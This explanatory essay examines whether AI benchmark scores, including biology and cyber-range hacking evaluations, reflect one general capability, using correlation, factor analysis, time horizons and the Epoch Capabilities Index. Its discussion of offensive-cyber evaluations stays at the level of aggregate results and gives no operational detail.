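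Of all these results, Zero Energy is the best evidence that a model can plan and carry out long tasks without human help, because the models had to find routes that nobody had prepared for them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, although it far outscored PhD biologists on World-Class Biology. Expert-level performance in biology therefore did not guarantee success in a long hacking operation, but the range is so hard that failing it is weak evidence of poor planning.

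### Open models on short and long tasks

Comparing hacking with biology changes both the subject and the length of the work. Changing only the length is a cleaner way to study how AI systems carry out long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* came close to this. It matched two open models from 2026 with earlier closed models that performed similarly. The narrow tasks allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the range allowed 100 million.

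| Open model | Closest match on 70 narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | matched Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | fell below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open models lagged further on the range than on the narrow tasks. If long attacks required only the skills that the narrow tasks measure, the lags should have been about the same. The difference suggests that long attacks require something more, and that these models had less of it than their scores on the narrow tasks would imply.

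The evidence is thin, though. Closed models come out only every few months, so a lag can take only certain values. GLM-5.2's two lags differ by a single release, Opus 4.6 versus Opus 4.5. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because there are far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which could matter more on long runs, where a poor scaffold has more chances to cause problems.

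It is also unclear why the open models stopped where they did. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and AISI notes that its data can't separate these explanations. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. This looks more like one hard obstacle than a gradual loss of direction, but a model that plans poorly and doesn't go back to look for another route would also stop suddenly. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a stalled model the solution to the step and seeing how far it then gets.

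AISI also warns against drawing inferences from these results to capabilities other than hacking.

### Cyber time horizons

Ranges are few and expensive to build, so researchers who want to measure a trend use collections of shorter tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a method similar to METR's, but with a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

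In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The test also has few tasks left that are hard enough to challenge these models. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable, but it makes the published horizons understate what the models can do.

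In a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that 50% horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

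The choice of budget made as much difference as about ten months of new models, the time it would take to go from 3.1 to 10.5 hours at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Some of the increase may come from the method, however. Lyptus got the higher figure by re-running the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. A second attempt helps even if the budget stays the same. If a model has a 50% chance on a task and the researchers repeat only the failures, it will pass 75% of the time.

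The estimates of how long humans take matter just as much. An earlier study, Peters (2025), *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models in mid-2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. At that pace, the horizon would have been about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus found a horizon of three hours for models from that month. Much of the gap probably comes from measurement. Peters ran each task once and based many difficulty estimates on the time of the first team to solve a CTF task. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that the fastest team's time is shorter than a typical expert's, which makes the models' horizons look shorter too.

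METR's software horizons provide a comparison. The 50% figures for software come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), converted here from days to months, and AISI calculated the 80% figure from METR's data:

| Success rate and period | Cyber doubling time | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, since late 2024 | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months |
| 50%, since 2024 | 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 2.9 months |
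| 50%, since 2019 | 9.8 months (Lyptus) | 6.4 months |

Cyber horizons grew more slowly in all three rows, but the difference ranges from slight to twofold. The studies used different models, budgets and tasks, and these choices can change a trend considerably. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The table supports the conclusion that both kinds of horizon have been doubling within months. It can't show whether the models that are best at hacking are also best at software tasks, because two skills could improve at the same pace in different models.

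### The overlap with METR's suite

Even a model-by-model comparison of cyber and general time horizons would have a problem, because cybersecurity is one of the three main subjects in METR's general suite. A model that improves only at hacking will therefore get a longer general horizon.

A simplified case shows how large this effect could be. Imagine a general score *G* that is the average of three scores, for software (*S*), machine learning (*M*) and cyber (*C*). Suppose that the three vary equally between models, with standard deviation *σ*, and have no correlation with each other. The correlation between the cyber score and the general score is then

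$$\mathrm{corr}(G, C) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(G, C)}{\sigma_G\,\sigma_C} = \frac{\sigma^2/3}{(\sigma/\sqrt{3})\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

In this case there is no shared ability, but a correlation of 0.58 could be mistaken for reasonable evidence of one. The real effect of including cyber tasks in METR's horizons will differ in size, because METR's three kinds of task don't have equal weights and a separate cyber test would use different exercises. Researchers could remove this effect by recalculating the horizons without the cyber tasks before comparing them with cyber scores.

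The overlap was especially large among tasks that take humans one to four hours, the range the best models were progressing through in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's first suite, points out that the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of the candidates for those 14 were CTF and machine learning tasks, so a developer could have lengthened its model's general horizon by training on CTFs, perhaps without meaning to.

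The same overlap could make a model look less capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks that took between two and four hours, most of which were CTFs. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training the model to hack. If this suspicion is right, a deliberate gap in hacking skill shortened the model's time horizon, which many people read as a measure of general ability.

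A researcher who co-wrote the original METR paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people misinterpret time horizons. The 2026 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But all 73 added tasks come from HCAST, the collection that supplied many of the original ones, so they make the estimates steadier but not necessarily more general.

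### What the tests leave out

Cyber tests are usually easier than real attacks in one important respect, because nobody defends the target. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of adding AI agents as defenders. Attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on static ranges and 0% to 55% of the time on defended ones. In one scenario, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines.

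These results matter for general agency as well as security, because a static range does very little to test whether an agent can make a new plan under time pressure. A plan that works on an undefended network will keep working, but an active defender can close the route the agent was using and force it to find another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations move beyond capture-the-flag exercises and passive targets to include active defenders.

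Even with a skilled defender, cyber tests would still have other omissions. The tester gives the agent its goal, and the agent can usually check whether it has succeeded, for example by seeing whether a flag is right or whether a machine accepts its commands. In the accounts project, two records of the same payment may disagree, with nothing in the system to show which is correct. The agent would have to notice the conflict, decide whether it matters and perhaps ask someone who remembers the payment.

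These tests also involve no people, since a range consists of machines and software. An agent never has to persuade a supplier to reply or find out what a manager meant by a vague instruction, and it does no physical work.

Mistakes also do little damage in cyber tests. An agent on a cyber range can try a hundred things that don't work and lose only tokens, and testers often count a model's best result over several attempts. A model working on a company's accounts might pay the same supplier twice, and it could not simply start again. Cyber tests show that a model can recover from errors that do little damage, but avoiding errors that can't be undone is a different skill.

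## How closely benchmark scores move together

A high biology or hacking score is evidence of a general ability to plan and act only if models that are strong in one domain are usually strong in others. Researchers check this with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per test.

### Correlation, components and factors

Here is an invented table of five models and their percentage scores on three tests:

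| Model | Biology | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The mathematics test is harder than the biology test, so the raw scores aren't comparable. A z-score makes them comparable by giving the number of standard deviations a model is above or below a test's average. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and is about 14.1 points on each test here. Model E's 80 in biology is 20 points above the average of 60, and dividing 20 by the standard deviation gives a z-score of 1.41.

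The correlation between two tests is the average, over all *n* models, of the product of their z-scores:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,\text{bio}}\; z_{i,\text{coding}}$$

A model's product is positive if it scores above average on both tests or below average on both, and negative if it scores above average on one and below on the other. The correlation is the average of these products and lies between −1 and 1. For biology and coding, the five products are 2, −0.5, 0, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs of tests also have a correlation of 0.7. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' positions in each ranking, and is also 0.7 here.

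All of this correlation comes from the best and worst models, E and A, which rank first and last on every test. Without them, the correlation between any two of the tests is −0.5, so the same tests can look closely related or opposed depending on which models are included.

Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to get their capability score, finds the weighted sum of z-scores that varies most between models. The three tests here are equally correlated, so they get equal weights, and the first component is simply a model's overall average on a different scale. When *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, the first component's share of the total variation is

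$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair among three tests correlates at *r* = 0.7, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 33% even if the tests were uncorrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Models can also differ widely even when the share is high. Models B, C and D all score exactly zero on this component, although B beats C by 20 points in coding and D beats B by 20 points in biology. The biology gap would matter to someone choosing a model for work in that field.

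Factor analysis starts with a hypothesis about where the correlations come from:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is model *i*'s level on a hidden factor that affects every test, the loading *λ*ⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that model on that test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The correlations of 0.7 in the invented table therefore imply that each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and that the factor accounts for 70% of the variation. The first component's 80% is higher because it also includes some of the variation specific to single tests.

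Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps only the factors larger than those that random data of the same size would produce.

A single strong factor in benchmark scores doesn't show that models have a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) takes this distinction from research on human intelligence. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but they still disagree about whether one underlying capacity causes the pattern.

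### Correlations between real benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set of 17 (15 according to its description of the method) and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark, as one would expect if skills rested largely on a shared ability.

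Some of the correlations rest on very few models, because Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of tests. If two tests were unrelated, five models would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orders). The median of so many pairs is more reliable than any one of them, but less reliable than a hundred separate studies would be, because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

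*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, shows how misleading small samples can be. One safety measure's correlation with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 0.85 in the first nine models but only 0.16 with 20 models. Two other measures seemed to move in opposite directions in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but their correlation in 18 models was 0.02.

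The range of models also affects the correlation, as it did in the invented table. The METR time horizons in Epoch AI's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so release date alone can produce a high correlation. Fiction.liveBench, another of the benchmarks, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from the others.

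### Factor analyses of many models

Correlations across larger samples of models are less likely to be due to chance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) examined the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Under a one-factor model, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.76 would correlate at about 0.58, so even the benchmarks least tied to the factor would predict each other moderately well.

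Ilić and Gignac published an older and larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, in 2024. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public repository, removed those that looked like near-copies and kept 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in humans.

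These studies and two others found a dominant first component or factor. The last column shows what its share would be if the tests were unrelated and the sample were very large:

| Study | Models | Tests | First component or factor | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% | 8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
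| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |

The share can be lower when the benchmarks are newer and more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component, whose weights were all positive, accounted for only about half of the variation in a set of benchmarks created since 2023. Many models had no score on some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models' scores.

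The choice of tests probably explains part of the high figure in Ilić and Gignac's study. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, which broad human intelligence tests usually include. Scores on their health questions had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on a mixed set that included computer security and marketing, but 0.75 with scores on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Knowledge of one subject was thus more closely correlated with knowledge of another than with multi-step reasoning, and even GSM8K doesn't test anything as long as three weeks of bookkeeping.

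Analyses of other benchmarks have also found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the average correlation was 0.56 and three factors fitted the data: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. The best had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted answers left out of the fitting somewhat better than a general factor alone.

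Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries on such leaderboards are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid this by removing models with similar names and the same size, but models with different names can still share a base model.

The general factor might also have weakened since 2024. Krakauer repeated the component analysis for separate periods, using four benchmarks each time. For models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. For models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. But the earlier period had eight models and the later one only four, too few to confirm a change. Haznitrama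 and colleagues found 75% in a much larger sample, which is some evidence against a general collapse. However, a sample that mixes strong and weak models could give a high share even if the strongest had begun to specialise.

Not every test score rises with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found a weak correlation between capability and several measures of bias, and a negative one between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A factor shared by the usual tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics therefore doesn't necessarily extend to everything a model does.

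### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one factor accounts for much of the variation, a single number can summarize many scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a number, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as its inputs. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so a simple average would favor models tested on the easier ones.

The ECI gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one. The new test must be harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new test, it is probably more capable than the first, even if nobody gave it the old one. The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

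$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b [C_m - D_b]}}$$

Here *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m* (its ECI), and *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope *α*_b sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. As in item response theory, the difficulty comes from the test-takers' scores. METR's time horizon instead bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks.

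ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. So as ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty well, but models far above it all score close to 100%, and models far below it all score close to 0%.

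Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the average of the range for its capability. The calculation uses only the model's benchmark scores, not its release date, developer or training compute. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies for an ECI if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

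The formula assumes that a model's capability is a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that this isn't true and defends it as the simplest approach to try. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, so it is a good approximation on the tests used to calculate it.

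Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The median is high partly because each benchmark helps determine the index, just as cyber tasks help determine METR's general time horizon. Predicting scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit the index would be a stricter test.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A low ECI therefore can't rule out a dangerous skill in a model trained for one purpose.

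### The missing dangerous domains

The published correlations mostly cover mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for hacking. SecureBio has used the ECI's method to make a biology index, but an index built only from biology tests can't show how closely biology scores track scores in other domains. Applying the median of 0.73 to virology or network intrusion assumes that scores in those domains correlate with other scores as they do in the domains Epoch AI studied.

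Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that general capability correlates closely not only with scores on WMDP's biology questions but also with scores on its cybersecurity questions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and chemistry questions (0.81), with higher scores meaning more correct answers. Both correlations are higher than the average of about 0.68 between their ordinary capability benchmarks. Like the biology result, though, they are evidence about what older models knew, not about planning or using tools.

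*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives a reason to doubt that knowledge and agency belong on one scale. It replaces the ECI's single capability with four and estimates how strongly each benchmark is tied to each of them. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions shared an axis with other science questions. Long tasks, such as those in the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, defined a different axis. The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index did.

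However, only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The test-takers also included groups of people. Some puzzles are easy for people but hard for models, and others are the reverse, so part of the advantage of four axes may come from differences between people and models. Distinct axes can also be strongly correlated, as knowledge and agency would be if a developer improved both in each new model.

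### Predicting one domain from another

Suppose that the correlation between two domains is known. How much can a score in one reveal about the other? If both scores are z-scores and follow a normal distribution, a model that is *z* standard deviations above average in the first domain will, on average, be *r* × *z* above average in the second. The second score has a variance of 1, and the first accounts for *r*² of it. That leaves 1 − *r*², so individual models will spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of

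$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Take a model that is two standard deviations above average in biology, which puts it ahead of about 98% of models. With *r* = 0.7, its expected score in the other domain is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The residual spread is √0.51, or about 0.71, so 95% of such models will fall between 0 and 2.8. With *r* = 0.9 the range is much narrower:

| Correlation | Expected score | 95% range | Chance of being at least 2 above average |
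|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 to 2.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 32% |

A correlation of 0.7 is about right for Epoch AI's benchmarks in different categories. Their rank correlation is 0.68, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.70 when scores follow a normal distribution. At that level, the outstanding biology model is almost certainly above average in the other domain, but possibly only slightly. It has a one in five chance of being equally outstanding there, and even a correlation of 0.9 would raise that chance to only about one in three.

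The same arithmetic applies to low scores. Suppose a developer worries about any model that is more than one standard deviation above average at long agentic tasks, and a new model's biology score is exactly average. The chance that the model is above that threshold is still 8% if the correlation is 0.7, and 1% if it is 0.9. Whether 8% is low enough depends on how bad it would be to miss such a model.

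Strong results in both biology and hacking are better evidence than a strong result in either alone. If all the correlations are 0.7, a model that is two standard deviations above average in one of them has an expected score in a third domain of 1.4 standard deviations above average. If it is that strong in both, the expected score rises to about 1.65, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 2.9. The gain is small because the two results contain some of the same information.

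These predictions hold only for models like the ones that produced the correlation. In a sample that goes back to 2019, one standard deviation can be larger than the whole gap between today's leading models. A prediction accurate to within one standard deviation may therefore be enough to tell that a model is recent, but not whether it is the best or the worst of the current generation.

### Scores that stand out

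The prediction is also too high if someone picked the domain because the model's score there was strikingly high. Suppose testers cover ten domains whose standardized scores all correlate at 0.7 with each other, and a model is exactly average on the shared factor. The domain-specific part of each score has a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's best score will typically be about 0.84 above average (1.54 × 0.55).

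The model's other nine scores would average slightly below zero, but a reader who hears only about that best score would multiply it by 0.7 and expect the model to be 0.59 above average in any other domain. Multiplying by 0.7 is valid only if the reported domain was chosen without looking at the results.

Developers have a reason to publicise their best results, and Epoch AI accepts that the scores in their reports may be cherry-picked. It tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Selection can also make models look worse. Epoch AI's component analysis suggests that benchmarks may attract attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, someone who judged a model by the most talked-about benchmark might underestimate it.

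Dangerous-capability evaluations avoid part of this problem, because developers choose biology and hacking in advance for the harm they could enable. If a developer tests every model in both domains and publishes every result, no score is included just because it was high. The bias returns when people single out a model because of its result in one domain. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, drew attention for an unusually large jump in hacking ability, so its hacking results probably overstate how far ahead it was in other domains.

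## Why benchmark scores move together

A correlation between hacking and other skills helps predict what a new model can do only if the cause of the correlation still applies to that model. There are three main explanations. One underlying ability may drive performance on every test. Or any two scores may rise together because newer and larger models do better at everything. Or developers may be investing in many separate skills at once because customers want models that can do many things.

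Suppose a new model gets an expert-level hacking score. Under the first explanation, it should also be good at moving a company's accounts, even if nobody trained it in bookkeeping. Under the second, the score mostly shows that the model is recent, which anyone could learn from its release date. Under the third, how well it handles the accounts depends on whether the developer also paid to train it in office work. All three explanations could be partly true.

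### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes the first and third explanations as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, developers can raise only one ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires unrelated work, and developers do all of it to satisfy their customers. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of mostly unfiltered web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

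Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both cases, so Epoch AI examined the variation left after the first component. A second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on four agentic benchmarks, and its largest negative weights were on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Claude models had the five highest scores on this component and OpenAI models had the five lowest, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

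Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The component shows only that these Claude models were better at agentic tasks, relative to mathematics and vision, than their overall level would suggest, but two models with the same overall score could still differ noticeably as agents. The negative weights don't show that one skill came at the expense of the other. The method requires the second set of weights to cancel out against the first, which is all positive, so some of the second set must be negative.

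Developers' spending might be stronger evidence. They invest heavily in specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability drove performance on every task. But Epoch AI points out that this training might generalise very well to other tasks. If it doesn't, models will keep improving at all kinds of tasks only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement separately.

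### A general factor without a general ability

In the contingent world that Epoch AI describes, scores rise together because developers work on every skill. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that independent skills can also produce a general factor if different tests draw on overlapping sets of those skills.

Godfrey Thomson was replying to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who believed that a general ability explained why people's test scores correlate. If a single factor causes all the correlations, each is the product of two loadings, so the correlations of any two tests, *a* and *b*, with other tests *p* and *q* are in a constant ratio:

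$$\frac{r_{ap}}{r_{bp}} = \frac{r_{aq}}{r_{bq}}$$

If arithmetic correlates with spelling twice as strongly as drawing does, it should also correlate with geography twice as strongly as drawing does. Spearman took this pattern as proof of a general factor. He considered whether several smaller factors, each shared by a few tests, might cause the correlations instead, but he assumed that these factors would not overlap.

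Thomson built ten imaginary tests out of dice. Each die stood for an independent skill, and a test score was the total of the dice that the test used. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to one test each. The other 36 belonged to several tests, but none to more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. If two tests use *n*₁ and *n*₂ dice and share *l* of them, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{l}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

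For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 0.24.

Thomson and some students then threw the full set of dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion gives a value of 1 when the pattern is perfect, and the dice passed with an average of 1.04. Thomson also compared the theoretical correlations with those from a set of tests that did have a general factor, made of 19 dice common to all ten tests. The two sets differed by only 0.016 on average. Distinguishing them would have required more than a thousand test-takers, which is more than most factor analyses of AI models have included.

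The dice could equally stand for skills such as reading error messages, keeping track of a long document or writing a script. A hacking exercise and the accounts project may share some of these skills but not others. The correlation between their scores would then depend on how much the skills overlap, which a general factor calculated from other benchmarks would not show.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on intelligence testing, shows how easily a single factor can account for much of the variation in test scores. Across a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average, although nothing had caused the correlations. The percentage is higher in most studies of AI models, but largely because the correlations between benchmarks are higher, and those correlations still need to be explained.

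Thomson called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went. Thomson later argued that the mind contains many "bonds", any of which might contribute to any test. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman against this later theory, arguing that something that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so the theory only divides general ability into small parts. This is a good reply to the later theory but a weaker one to the dice experiment, where no die contributed to more than half of the tests.

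Tredoux also objects that the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so something has to organise the work, and adding up independent contributions leaves this out. The objection is especially relevant to agents. A model might be able to read invoices, write scripts and draft emails, yet still switch off a company's old accounting system before checking the new one. If one organising ability served every long task, it would be close to general agentic capability, which exams made of separate questions hardly measure.

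More tables of correlations are unlikely to settle the dispute. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two theories and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the scores themselves, though so far this is only an idea for a test. If there are fewer factors than tests, the factors limit which combinations of scores test-takers can be expected to get, while a very large number of separate abilities may not.

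### Removing the shared trend

The second explanation is easier to check, because researchers know when developers released their models. Date adjustment removes from each benchmark the part of its scores that release date predicts, to see what correlation remains. For each benchmark *j*, a researcher fits a straight line through the scores:

$$z_{j} = \beta_{0j} + \beta_{1j}\,d + e_{j}$$

Here *d* is a model's release date and *e*ⱼ is how far the model is above or below the line. The researcher then repeats the analysis with these deviations in place of the scores. For two benchmarks, the correlation between deviations is

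$$r_{12 \cdot d} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1d}\,r_{2d}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1d}^2)(1 - r_{2d}^2)}}$$

where *r*₁₂ is the ordinary correlation and *r*₁d and *r*₂d are the benchmarks' correlations with release date. Suppose that all three are 0.7. The adjusted correlation is then (0.7 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.41. If each benchmark instead had a correlation of 0.84 with date, the adjusted correlation would be roughly zero, and the trend would account for the whole relationship.

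If one underlying ability exists and has grown over time, adjusting for the time trend removes that growth along with everything else that came with newer models. A large drop in the correlation would therefore not refute the idea of such an ability. A correlation that remains after the adjustment is more informative, because it shows that the trend does not fully explain it.

Krakauer made this adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. This result is better supported than the paper's main claim that the general factor has risen and fallen, which relies on very few models per period. The first component also accounted for 77% of the variation among seven models released between April and September 2024, a period that left little time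 for a trend. Krakauer considers correlations across models released so close together the strongest evidence that the factor is more than a statistical by-product.

After removing the first component, Krakauer also found that 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as evidence of trade-offs between specialised skills. But an average near that value is almost inevitable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining values must then add up to about zero. If those values vary across models by a similar amount on each benchmark, the average correlation between benchmarks will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

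Another way to remove the trend is to adjust for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the internal values set during training). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns did this for 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The adjustment lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the correlation, but most tasks remained moderately correlated.

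Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in these scores, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, is a proxy for scale. The evidence for this is mixed. Size explained just under half of the variation in that factor. Kearns's preferred analysis controls for size and also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings. It splits most of the shared variation between three factors (41%, 36% and 14%). But rescaling without controlling for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence of what size contributes.

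### Zhu's test on recent models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for release date rather than model size, because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models. The study is especially relevant because it covers recent models and includes agentic work. Zhu used a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis as of July 6, 2026, and excluded models with too few scores. This left 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning or effort setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

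Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work or the use of tools over many steps. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench covers conversations in which an agent must use tools. The other eight test knowledge, scientific coding, handling long documents and following instructions. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data.

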